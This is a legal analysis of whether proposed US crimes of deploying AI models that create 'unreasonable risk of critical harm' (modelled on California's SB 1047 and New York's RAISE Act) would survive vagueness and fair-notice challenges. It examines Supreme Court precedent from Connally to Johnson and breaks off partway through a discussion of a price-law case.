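# Vagueness and fair-notice limits on crimes of creating unacceptable AI risk

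## What the proposed offences say and which rules limit them

A risk-creation offence is the crime of creating a forbidden danger, even if nobody is harmed. A drunk driver who gets home safely, for example, has still broken the law. Some American lawmakers want a similar rule for artificial intelligence, so that a company or its officers could be punished for building or releasing a system that is too dangerous, before it has hurt anyone. Defining "too dangerous" is difficult. In the United States, a criminal law must make clear beforehand what it forbids, and it must not leave prosecutors and juries to decide that for themselves.

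### "Unreasonable risk of critical harm"

Two state legislatures have passed bills built around this phrase, beginning with California's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, applied mainly to AI models that had taken more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Bills commonly use a compute threshold like this to identify frontier models, meaning those at or near the most capable of their time. SB 1047 barred a developer from using a covered model, or offering it to the public, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative of it "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". The ban did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation.

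Critical harm covered four kinds of harm. The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that the model carried out or gave precise instructions for. The third was harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would be a serious enough crime. The fourth was other grave harms "of comparable severity". The California Legislature did not specify how many casualties would count as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

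People disagreed sharply about what the bill meant. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists descriptions of it ranging from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", and attributes part of the final amendment to possible misreadings of the text. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...". The legislature passed it in June 2025. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property. The harm had to come about through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something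 that would be a crime for a human. If a human wrongdoer used the model to cause the harm, the developer was responsible only when its own activities were a substantial factor, the wrongdoer's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

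The California and New York bills both gave figures for the size of the model. For the size of the harm, California's gave a figure for damage but not for casualties, and New York's gave both. Neither bill defined "unreasonable risk", or specified how likely the harm must be or whether a model's benefits count in its favour. California's came closest to giving guidance. It listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. But these were "relevant but not conclusive", and they concerned care. The ban on release depended on the risk itself, so a developer could in principle have taken reasonable care and still broken the ban.

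Justine Gluck's October 2025 chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, listed New York's ban under "strict liability", meaning liability regardless of what the defendant knew or intended. The label is partly right because the ban required no particular state of mind. But a court applying the word "unreasonable" could weigh precautions and benefits, which ordinary strict liability leaves little room for.

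Both bills relied mainly on civil enforcement, and neither attached a prison term to the ban. In California, the attorney general could have sued for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that just met the $100 million threshold, the maximum first penalty would have been about $10 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The New York State Senate set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and did not require harm or an imminent threat.

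New York then removed the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the basis of amendments. Gluck found in an updated chart of January 2026 that these brought the act close to SB 53, the disclosure law California adopted in September 2025. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that carries out the amendments, repeals and replaces the June article. It keeps the 10^26 line, the billion-dollar figure, written safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours and civil suits by the attorney general. It drops the deployment ban, the duty to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risk, and the special conditions for harm by a human wrongdoer. "Deploy" now covers only supplying a model to outsiders, although developers must still assess the risks of internal use. Maximum penalties fall to $1 million for a first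 violation and $3 million for later ones.

The amended act replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", defined as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property loss, in a single incident. The New York State Legislature also added a model's escape from its developer's or user's control as a way for such an incident to happen. However, the new term has a much smaller role in the act than the old one had. A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and then comply with it. The penalty clause covers missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. A company that truthfully reports a high risk, follows its framework and releases the model anyway does not violate that clause.

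No US law now in force appears to make creating large-scale AI risk a crime in itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that runs to June 2026, found no federal framework for frontier AI. It also found that the strictest state proposals had failed while milder ones became law. The laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Many states have general offences, such as reckless endangerment, that might apply to a developer in an extreme case, but legislatures did not write them with AI in mind.

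Tennessee came closest to an exception. A bill of December 2025, SB 1493, would have made it a Class A felony to knowingly train an AI to do certain things, including, according to the National Law Review, simulating a human being. The governor signed SB 1493 in May 2026, but the official description on FastDemocracy refers to a report on artificial intelligence due in January 2027, and Ungovr, a tracker of AI laws, says the bill was cut back to a study. The State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* also lists a new offence of coercive suicide. FastDemocracy's *SB 1815* says that, as first introduced, the offence covered the owner of an AI system that encourages someone to commit suicide. Even that version concerned what a system tells one person, and a prosecutor would not have had to show that a model was too risky to release.

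*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a federal proposal sponsored by Sanders and Casar, would create a crime of the broader kind. It proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate its prohibitions, which are based on what an AI system can do. ABC News reported the proposal in September in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

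### A model clause

No legislature has yet enacted the California and New York phrase as a crime. To see how it would fare, it helps to have a specific text, and the following one is invented:

> Whoever recklessly deploys a frontier model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm commits a felony.

A felony is a serious crime that normally carries more than a year in prison. "Deploys", "frontier model" and "critical harm" are defined as in the June 2025 RAISE Act, so the clause leaves out California's open-ended category of comparable harms. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused deployed the model, that it was a frontier model, that it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and that the accused acted recklessly. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone died or lost money.

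"Recklessly" is the only word in the clause taken from criminal law rather than from the two bills. It is a mental-state requirement (also called *mens rea* or scienter), a rule about what the accused must have known, intended or disregarded. American criminal law mostly uses four mental states, with definitions that follow the Model Penal Code, an influential template from 1962.

- Intent: the person acts in order to bring about the forbidden result.
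- Knowledge: the person is aware of the relevant facts, or practically certain that the result will follow.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- Negligence: the person fails to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

The line between recklessness and negligence matters most for AI developers. An executive who releases a model despite an alarming test report may be reckless, while one who never orders the tests may be only negligent. The model clause would not cover the latter conduct unless the executive already knew of the danger. Both legislatures specified mental states elsewhere in their bills, but not in the deployment ban. California's penalties for auditors applied in some cases only to those who broke the rules "intentionally or with reckless disregard", and New York forbade developers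 to "knowingly" make false statements in their safety documents.

### The rules that limit it

The vagueness doctrine determines whether a law is clear enough to enforce. It comes from the Due Process Clauses of the Constitution, which forbid the federal government and the states from taking away a person's liberty without fair legal process. A criminal law fails if ordinary people cannot learn from it what conduct is punishable, a requirement called fair notice. It also fails if it is so open-ended that officials and juries can decide for themselves whom to punish. Critics of the RAISE Act raised both concerns, though as policy objections to a civil bill. Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, raised the notice problem by asking how a laboratory could establish before release whether its model created an unreasonable risk, and saw "a sea of gray area" around the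 ban. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to determine what counts as unreasonable. This overstates the power, since the attorney general could only bring a case and a court would decide it. But an official with no fixed standard to apply would still choose whom to sue or, under the model clause, whom to charge.

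A criminal law can be clear enough to survive a vagueness challenge and still have two plausible meanings. If ordinary methods of interpretation leave a real ambiguity, the rule of lenity requires the court to read the law in the defendant's favour, which narrows its reach but leaves it in force. Suppose that the model clause left "deploys" undefined, and a company ran a dangerous model only for its own engineers. The word could cover that use, as it did in New York's June 2025 text, or it could mean release to outsiders, as it does in the amended one. A court that could not settle the point from the statute's language, structure and purpose would adopt the second meaning and acquit.

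The nondelegation doctrine limits a legislature's power to let others make law. The Constitution gives federal lawmaking power to Congress, which may leave decisions to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. State constitutions have their own versions, some of them stricter. The doctrine has little bearing on the model clause as written, because the clause delegates nothing to an agency. It becomes important if a legislature tries to fix the vague phrase by having a regulator set a number. Under California's SB 1047, for example, a state agency was to set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027 and revise it every year, targeting models with a "significant risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms". If a felony depended on that threshold, the agency would partly decide who could commit it.

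### Prison before any harm

Courts accept more imprecision in civil laws than in criminal ones because, as the Supreme Court explained in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the consequences of an unclear law are less severe when the penalty is civil. The June 2025 RAISE Act also let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction or a declaration, so a judge could have ruled on whether a particular release was lawful without punishing anyone. Under the model clause, a court might first rule authoritatively on what "unreasonable" means when it convicts someone. Lenity is a rule for laws that punish, so it is doubtful that it would have applied to the two civil bans.

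The absence of harm adds a separate difficulty. In a manslaughter trial, the jury starts from a death and asks how the defendant's conduct led to it. Under the model clause, there may be no event to start from, and the case rests mostly on an estimate of risk. Suppose one team of experts puts the chance that a model will cause critical harm in its first year at 1 in 100, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. A year without such harm has a probability of 99 percent on the first estimate and 99.99 percent on the second, so it gives the jury hardly any help in deciding which team was right.

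A legislature could avoid this by requiring actual harm, but then prosecutors could not act until a hundred people had died, and the law's supporters want to prevent those deaths. Drunk-driving laws punish dangerous conduct even when it harms no one, and they still give clear notice, largely because they state a blood-alcohol level, usually 0.08 percent, that police can measure and drivers can look up. Developers have no equivalent figure. Frazier observed in June 2025 that academics, researchers and the laboratories had proposed many ways to reduce the risk of critical harm but had not agreed on any.

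## How courts decide that a criminal law is too vague

A criminal law can be clear enough without a numerical limit like the 0.08 percent in drunk-driving laws, and most crimes have no such limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), the test for vagueness has two parts, fair notice and protection against arbitrary enforcement. A law that fails either part is void. Courts apply the test more strictly to some kinds of law than to others, and they limit who can bring a challenge.

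### Notice to an ordinary person

An Oklahoma law required contractors on state projects to pay their workers "not less than the current rate of per diem wages in the locality". Each day of underpayment was a separate offence, punishable by a fine of $50 to $500 or three to six months in jail. When a company building bridges near the town of Cleveland paid some labourers $3.20 a day, the state labour commissioner told it that the current rate was $3.60 and threatened to prosecute. His survey had found local employers paying from $3.00 to $4.05.

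The company sued, and in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) the U.S. Supreme Court found the law too uncertain to enforce. A law denies due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application". Employers paid many different wages, and the law gave no way to tell whether "current rate" meant the lowest, the highest or the average. "Locality" was also unclear, since two people walking away from a bridge would probably disagree about where its locality ended. An Oklahoma court had defined the word as "near the place", which left open how near. Better information would not have helped the company, because even the commissioner, who had the wage figures, had to pick one.

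The justices also explained why the Court had upheld other laws that looked imprecise. Some used a technical term that the people they governed already understood. Some used words with a settled meaning in the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, even though applying them involved a question of degree. For others, the text or the subject of the law supplied some standard.

A noise ordinance in Rockford, Illinois, survived a vagueness challenge largely because it dealt specifically with schools. It prohibited people on grounds next to a school in session from wilfully making "any noise or diversion which disturbs or tends to disturb" the school's good order. In April 1969, about 200 people demonstrated outside a Rockford high school over Black students' grievances. Police arrested 40 of them, and a court fined Richard Grayned $25 under the ordinance.

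In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court called the question close but upheld an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The city had not specified how much disturbance was too much, but judges and juries could measure it against a normal school day. The ordinance also fixed the time and place, and it required prosecutors to show that the defendant had acted deliberately and that the noise had caused the disruption. The justices were concerned about "tends to disturb", but accepted it because the Illinois courts had narrowed similar words in a Chicago ordinance, and they expected the Rockford ordinance to be limited in the same way to actual or imminent disruption. A year earlier, the Court had struck down a Cincinnati ordinance against groups who behaved in a manner "annoying to persons passing by", because whether they broke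 the law depended entirely on who was passing.

### Arbitrary enforcement

An ordinance in Jacksonville, Florida, punished a long list of people with up to 90 days in jail, including "rogues and vagabonds", "common night walkers", "habitual loafers" and anyone strolling about "without any lawful purpose or object". Police arrested two white women and two Black men who were driving from a restaurant to a nightclub, and charged them with "prowling by auto". They charged another man with loitering in a driveway after officers had told him to get out of a car there. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held the ordinance void both because it gave no fair notice and because it covered so much innocent behaviour, such as walking at night when unable to sleep, that the police could arrest almost anyone they chose.

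By the time of *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court regarded enforcement as the more important half of the test. The case concerned a California law that punished people who wandered the streets "without apparent reason or business" and refused to identify themselves to an officer. State courts read the law to require "credible and reliable" identification. Police detained or arrested Edward Lawson under it about 15 times in less than two years, but he was prosecuted only twice and convicted once. The state's side confirmed at oral argument that a suspect broke the law unless the officer was satisfied with the identification. Depending on the officer, a jogger without papers might only have to give a name and address, or might have to answer questions about the route. The Court struck the law down because the legislature had not given police even "minimal guidelines."

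Under Chicago's 1992 gang ordinance, an officer who reasonably believed that someone in a loitering group was a gang member had to order the whole group to leave. Only people who disobeyed committed a crime, which looked like a safeguard, but the ordinance defined "loiter" as "to remain in any one place with no apparent purpose". In three years the police issued more than 89,000 orders and arrested more than 42,000 people.

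In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), six U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the ordinance's definition of loitering left too much to the officer's discretion. The police department's internal rules limited enforcement to certain areas, which it kept secret, but the majority found these rules insufficient. Three of the six also found that the ordinance failed to give notice. They reasoned that the order to leave could not fix this because it came only after the loitering, and people need to know what is prohibited before they do it.

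### How strict the test is

The laws in California, Chicago and Jacksonville applied to anyone in a public place. Courts give more leeway to laws that govern businesses. The leading case is *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). The village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", and violators faced fines of up to $500 a day. The Flipside, a shop there, sold pipes and "roach clips", which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette, and displayed books such as *Marijuana Grower's Guide* near coloured rolling papers. It sued before the village had tried to fine it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ordinance and explained what makes the vagueness test stricter or looser.

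Courts apply the vagueness test more strictly to laws with criminal penalties and less strictly to business regulation. Business laws usually cover a narrow subject, and companies plan ahead and can be expected to read the rules. They may also be able to ask an agency what a rule means. Hoffman Estates had a procedure for this, which the Flipside did not use. A mental-state requirement can also make up for some vagueness, especially by giving people better notice, since a shop can hardly market an item for drug use without intending to. Perhaps the most important factor is whether the law threatens constitutional rights. If it interferes with free speech, for example, courts demand more precision.

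Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* criticises these factors as "blunt categorizations". A risk-creation offence for AI companies illustrates the difficulty because it is both a criminal law, which calls for strict review, and a business regulation, which calls for lenient review. The justices did not say how to weigh the factors against each other. In *Hoffman Estates*, the village conceded that its civil ordinance was "quasi-criminal", and the justices avoided the problem by finding the ordinance clear enough for the Flipside even under the test for criminal laws.

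What counts as notice also depends on whether the law applies to a specialised audience. The lower court had objected that the village never explained what a roach clip was, but the justices answered that the term was clear enough in the drug paraphernalia trade and that the shop could easily have looked it up. By the same reasoning, a limit of 10^26 training operations could give an AI developer adequate notice even though it would mean nothing to most people. So could terms such as "fine-tuning" (further training of an existing model), as long as developers use them in much the same way.

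Expertise does not help, however, when a field has no shared standard. The bridge builder in *Connally* hired labourers for a living and presumably knew more about local wages than most people, but the trade had no single "current rate" for him to know. AI developers are in a similar position if they understand their models well but do not agree on how much risk is too much. A court might even expect them to know better than anyone that they disagree, and so to recognise that they can only guess what the law prohibits.

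### Who can complain

In a facial challenge, a person claims that a law is invalid as written, for everyone, while in an as-applied challenge they claim only that it is invalid for their own conduct. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a facial vagueness challenge to a law that does not restrict constitutionally protected conduct succeeds only if the law is vague in all its applications. The court therefore looks first at what the challenger did, and someone whose conduct the law clearly covers cannot argue that the law is unclear for others. The reasoning is that a law is vague on its face only if it contains no standard at all, so "an imprecise but comprehensible normative standard" is enough for the law to survive.

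In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied this rule strictly. A federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support", including training and expert advice, to a foreign terrorist organisation. Several American groups wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the government had listed as such an organisation, how to resolve disputes peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations. They sued before anyone had charged them. A federal appeals court found some of the law's terms vague after considering other situations they might cover. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the law plainly covered teaching people to petition the United Nations, which is training, so these groups could not argue that it was vague in harder cases, even though the teaching was a form of speech.

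Five years later, in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court appeared to loosen the rule. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that a vague provision does not become constitutional merely because it clearly covers some conduct. He pointed to a law against "unreasonable" prices that the Court had struck down in 1921, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would surely have been unreasonable. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* discusses *Johnson* alongside two other decisions that struck down federal provisions about "substantial" or "serious potential" risk.

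Earlier opinions supported this. The majority in *Kolender* noted that the Court had sometimes struck down criminal laws that could have had valid applications. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in *Morales* that if a law gives officers unlimited discretion, every use of it is invalid, even against people who clearly deserved it.

The older rule still applies after *Johnson*. In *United States v. Hasson* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a defendant whose conduct a law clearly prohibits cannot bring a facial vagueness challenge to it. So the government can no longer defend a vague law just by describing conduct the law clearly covers, but a defendant who engaged in such conduct may still lose a facial challenge.

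### Civil penalties and the origins of the doctrine

Justice Neil Gorsuch has questioned whether courts should tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), a deportation case and therefore formally a civil matter, four justices applied the strict criminal standard because deportation is such a severe penalty. Gorsuch, who provided the fifth vote, saw no good reason to require less clarity from other civil laws. They can also take away a person's home or professional licence, or confine someone indefinitely in an institution, and many of these penalties are worse than those for minor crimes.

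A legislature worried about vagueness in an AI bill might replace a felony with a large civil penalty, like those in New York's June 2025 bill. Under current law this would probably help, although courts can look past the civil label, as the "quasi-criminal" drug ordinance shows. On Gorsuch's view it might not help at all. His argument about severity is persuasive, but a prison sentence and a criminal record still differ in kind from a fine that a large company can pay.

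Justice Clarence Thomas questioned in *Johnson* and again in *Dimaya* whether the Due Process Clause, as originally understood, allows courts to strike down vague laws at all. He argued that early American judges dealt with unclear criminal laws by reading them narrowly, and that the Supreme Court began to strike them down for vagueness only in the early twentieth century, often to the benefit of businesses fighting regulation (as in *Connally*).

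Gorsuch replied with an English example that the jurist William Blackstone described in the eighteenth century. Parliament had made it a serious crime to steal "sheep, or other cattle". Judges thought "other cattle" too loose and gave the words no effect until Parliament listed the animals it meant. Thomas can fairly answer that the judges left the rest of the law standing, but for someone accused of stealing a cow, the result was the same as if they had struck the law down. If Thomas's view prevailed, a developer could still ask a court to read an AI offence narrowly, but could not have it struck down for vagueness.

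The Court does not appear to have decided a criminal case on vagueness grounds in 2025 or 2026. The summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Review* (2025) mentions criminal cases about crimes of violence, fraud and excessive force from the term that began in October 2024, but none about vagueness. The nearest case since then is *United States v. Hemani* (June 2026), about a law that bars an "unlawful user" of drugs from having a gun. NPR's *Supreme Court sides with marijuana user who was barred from owning guns* (2026) reports that the Court agreed with Hemani's concerns, which included the vagueness of that phrase. But according to Dixon's *Case Summary* (2026), the Court held that the ban violated the Second Amendment right to bear arms as applied to a regular marijuana user. That holding would leave the vagueness test unchanged.

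### Testing the model clause

Because the model clause creates a felony, a court would probably start with the strict standard for criminal laws. The prosecution would reply that frontier developers are sophisticated businesses and that the clause requires recklessness. The argument about sophistication would be weaker against a university or small firm that hosts a frontier model built by someone else. The clause might reach such defendants because it applies to "whoever" deploys a model.

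The clause also has no agency to administer it, so a developer cannot get an official interpretation, an option that helped in *Hoffman Estates*. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, might also argue that publishing them is speech. Courts have not settled that question for AI models, but if they agreed, they would apply a stricter test.

Most of the clause should give adequate notice. A developer can work out how much computing went into its model and knows whether it has released the model or used it internally. The threshold for critical harm is also numerical. When a human wrongdoer is involved, the definition uses phrases such as "substantial factor", which require judgment, but courts already use them to decide who is responsible for an injury. "Recklessly" has an established definition in criminal law.

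A developer would compare the remaining phrase, "unreasonable risk", to Oklahoma's "current rate". If the company's best estimate is a 1 in 10,000 chance of critical harm, the clause gives no figure for deciding whether that is too high, just as the Oklahoma law gave none for deciding whether $3.20 was too low. The prosecution would prefer the comparison with Rockford, where the context made a loose phrase clear enough. But the Rockford court could look at whether lessons had stopped, and here there may be no harm yet to look at. The prosecution may do better to argue that "unreasonable" has a settled legal meaning, because juries have long used it to judge risky behaviour. Whether that meaning is clear enough for this crime depends on how courts have treated similar words in other criminal laws.

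Arbitrary enforcement of an AI-risk crime would look different from arbitrary enforcement in the street cases. A prosecutor would bring charges after an investigation and would have to prove the risk to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. Few companies could be defendants. In *Hoffman Estates*, the justices said fair warning is the main question when someone challenges a business regulation before it is enforced, but the ordinance in that case carried a fine of at most $500 a day.

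Suppose four companies release equally capable models with similar safeguards, and a prosecutor charges only the one whose chief executive has criticised the governor. If "unreasonable risk" has no settled meaning, a judge would have trouble telling whether the prosecutor had applied the law or acted on a grudge. A jury trial would not fully solve the problem, because *Grayned* also warns against leaving basic policy decisions to juries.

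The result could also depend on who brings the challenge. If a developer challenged the clause on its face, the state would cite an extreme case, such as a company that releases a model without safeguards after its own tests show that it can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Under *Hoffman Estates*, that example could defeat the challenge. After *Johnson*, it should not be enough by itself, and the court would still have to decide whether the clause contains a usable standard. A company that had done this would have a weak case, because many courts would find its conduct clearly covered and would not consider whether the clause is vague in other cases.

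A company with serious safeguards, whose experts disagreed about the size of the risk, would have a much better as-applied challenge. It might be able to sue before releasing the model, as the groups in *Holder* sued before being prosecuted, but it would need to show a credible threat of prosecution. Lawson could point to about 15 encounters with the police, while the first developer to challenge a new law might have only its own risk estimates and a planned release date.

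## What courts have said about crimes of unreasonable or substantial risk

Many crimes depend on a judgment of degree. A jury decides whether a driver was going dangerously fast for the road, or whether a householder used too much force against an intruder, and neither the driver nor the householder could have looked up the answer beforehand. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted such crimes in 1913, but over the next eight years it struck down two laws on prices that seem at first no vaguer.

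### A matter of degree

Federal prosecutors charged officers of the American Naval Stores Company, a turpentine and rosin trader in Savannah, Georgia, with conspiring to restrain and monopolise trade. The alleged methods included selling far below cost to ruin competitors and trying to bribe their employees. The Sherman Act of 1890 made such conspiracies a crime, but in 1911 the Supreme Court had limited the act to "undue" restraints. The officers argued that this left the criminal part too vague to enforce, because a man could go to prison if his honest judgment differed from that of a less competent jury.

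In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that in many areas of law "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree, that is, as the jury later estimates it. His main example was homicide. A killing may be murder, manslaughter or an accident, depending on how dangerous the act was by common experience in the circumstances the killer knew about. A driver who kills someone by driving furiously into a crowd might be guilty of murder even if he expected nobody to die, and one who kills someone by driving negligently might be guilty of manslaughter even if he thought he was being careful.

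The Court upheld the law but reversed the officers' convictions on another ground. The trial judge had let the jury convict based on any one of the alleged methods, and one of them, falsifying the grades of rosin, proved only that somebody had cheated.

Holmes's homicide examples all involve a death, so the Sherman Act offence is a better guide to a crime that requires no harm. Holmes held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the officers had done anything beyond conspiring, so the crime could be complete before any competitor lost money. *Nash* therefore supports punishing people under a standard of degree before harm occurs. But Holmes also relied on people knowing from "common experience" what is dangerous, and there is much less common experience of releasing frontier models than of driving into crowds.

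### Prices in an imaginary market

A year later Holmes wrote an opinion that reached the opposite result. Kentucky had banned business combinations that controlled prices, then allowed farmers to pool their tobacco and other crops to get better prices. The state's highest court reconciled these provisions by holding that any combination was lawful unless it set a price above or below the "real value" of the goods. It defined real value as the market value "under fair competition, and under normal market conditions". Juries in three counties convicted International Harvester, a combination of farm-machinery makers, of charging more than real value.

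The company's prices had risen by 10 to 15 percent since the combination formed in 1902. In its defence, the company offered evidence that materials had gone up by 20 to 25 percent and labour by 27.5 percent. Kentucky replied that the company could not count the higher price of materials, because it had bought them more cheaply through a subsidiary that belonged to the combination. Finding the real value meant working out what harvesters would have cost without any effect of the combination.

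In *International Harvester Co. of America v. Kentucky* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court held that nobody could know what a market price would have been after nine or more years of competition that never took place, among buyers living under different conditions. People can usually find out an actual market price, but working out this hypothetical one was a problem "no human ingenuity could solve". Holmes distinguished this from the ordinary uncertainty of jury trials, since even the most astute businessman could not have worked out the price.

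Holmes also explained why the officers in *Nash* had been in a better position. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that the antitrust standard "deals with the actual, not with an imaginary condition other than the facts". He compared it to negligence, where conduct shades from plainly lawful to obviously illegal and any exact line would be artificial and unjust. Civil courts had decided many restraint-of-trade cases, and business practice was familiar, so common sense could keep a trader safely within the law.

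### Fifty pounds of sugar

The distinction between actual and imaginary facts does not explain the next case, which involved real sales at real prices. A federal law from the First World War, amended in 1919, punished anyone who wilfully made "any unjust or unreasonable rate or charge" when dealing in necessaries. The maximum penalty was two years in prison and a $5,000 fine. Prosecutors charged the Cohen Grocery Company of St. Louis with selling about 50 pounds of sugar for $10.07 and a 100-pound bag for $19.50.

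The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless struck the provision down in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the sugar case that Justice Scalia later cited in *Johnson*. Chief Justice Edward White objected that the provision "forbids no specific or definite act". He agreed with the trial judge that enforcing it would be like enforcing a law against everything that a court and jury found unreasonable and harmful to the public.

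He supported this with a list of the tests that trial judges had invented. A judge in New York told jurors to consider what the seller had paid, but not how far the market price had risen since. A judge in Washington State said the seller could charge current market value plus expenses and a reasonable profit, and that the original cost mattered only as evidence of that value. A judge in Georgia started from peacetime prices. A judge in North Carolina thought a seller could break the law even while making a loss.

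A judge in Tennessee gave the example of a dealer who buys one lot of shoes at $8 a pair and an identical lot at $12 after prices have risen, then sells them all at $18. The judge considered the sale of the first lot clear profiteering. The dealer could have gone to prison in Tennessee, but he would have been innocent under the instructions given in Washington State if $18 was a fair price at the time of sale.

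White said that earlier decisions such as *Nash* had involved laws whose text or subject provided "a standard of some sort". "Undue" is no more exact than "unreasonable", but antitrust law had taken it from a long line of decisions about restraints of trade, while "unreasonable" in the food law had no such history. A law can therefore fail either because it makes a jury measure something that never existed, or because it gives the jury no standard for judging something that did. Proving that a company released a model would meet only the first objection.

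### Explosives, musicians and milk

The Supreme Court was more tolerant of imprecise laws in three later cases, where the laws required businesses or unions to exercise judgment. The first, *Boyce Motor Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1952), is probably the closest to AI because it concerned a dangerous product and the precautions for handling it. A federal regulation required drivers carrying explosives or inflammable liquids to avoid tunnels, crowded streets and similar places "so far as practicable". Knowingly violating it was a crime. Prosecutors accused Boyce of sending trucks loaded with carbon bisulphide, an inflammable liquid, through the Holland Tunnel into New York City three times. On the third trip, the cargo exploded and injured about 60 people.

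The indictment charged the first two trips even though they ended safely. The offence did not require injury or death, though either could raise the maximum sentence from one year to ten. In that respect it was a risk-creation offence, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the regulation by six votes to three.

The majority relied mainly on how much the government would have to prove. The government had to show that Boyce could have taken another route that was commercially practicable and appreciably safer, and that the company either knew about this route and deliberately chose the tunnel or wilfully failed to look for one. If every route across the lower Hudson was about equally dangerous, Boyce had done nothing illegal. The majority also noted that the regulator had spent more than three years on the wording, and that the trucking industry had commented on drafts and attended hearings. It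 said it was fair to make a company that "deliberately goes perilously close" to forbidden conduct take the risk of crossing the line.

Justice Robert Jackson argued in dissent that any route to Brooklyn would have gone through crowded streets and over a bridge or viaduct or through a tunnel, and that the regulation gave no way to rank the routes. As he read it, even the most careful driver could break it. He thought expert witnesses would not help, because there was no standard for testing their opinions or for choosing between them when they disagreed. He thought a duty to take "reasonable care" would have been clearer, because a company would at least know what to aim for, though it might still misjudge what a jury would call reasonable.

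The model clause has the same weakness, since a developer might take great care and still release an AI model whose remaining risk a jury finds unreasonable. The developer would be guilty only if it acted recklessly, but the clause does not specify how much care is enough. The majority in *Boyce* was persuaded because a jury could compare two routes and say which was safer without deciding how much danger is acceptable in general. Under the model clause, guilt does not depend on whether the developer had a safer alternative.

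The second case, *United States v. Petrillo* (1947), concerned a federal law that made it a crime to force a radio station to hire more people than "the number of employees needed". According to the charges, the union leader James Petrillo withdrew three musicians from a station, told others not to work there and posted a picket to make the station hire three people it did not need. A lower court found the law too vague because people could not tell in advance how many employees a station needs.

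The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Hugo Black accepted that many factors affect how many workers a job requires, but said the same is true of most questions that juries decide. He said that hard cases near the line do not make a law void. He could not think of better wording, and nobody had suggested any. If the objection were sound, he reasoned, no legislature could ever ban the practice, and the Constitution "does not require impossible standards". Three justices dissented. They accepted words such as "force" and "intimidation", whose meaning was clear from experience, but objected that the law was indefinite about what the force had to be aimed at.

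A prosecutor could use Black's argument to defend "unreasonable risk" by saying that nobody has found a more exact phrase that covers all the dangerous releases. The argument is weaker here than it was for radio stations because legislators have other wordings to choose from, such as limits on what a model can do, though each has its own problems.

The third case involved a form of the word "unreasonable," which the Supreme Court had found too vague in a 1921 case. A 1936 law punished anyone who sold goods at "unreasonably low prices" in order to destroy competition or drive out a rival. Prosecutors charged National Dairy, a nationwide company, and one of its vice-presidents. They said the company had used profits from elsewhere to sell milk below cost in and around Kansas City and drive small dairies out of business.

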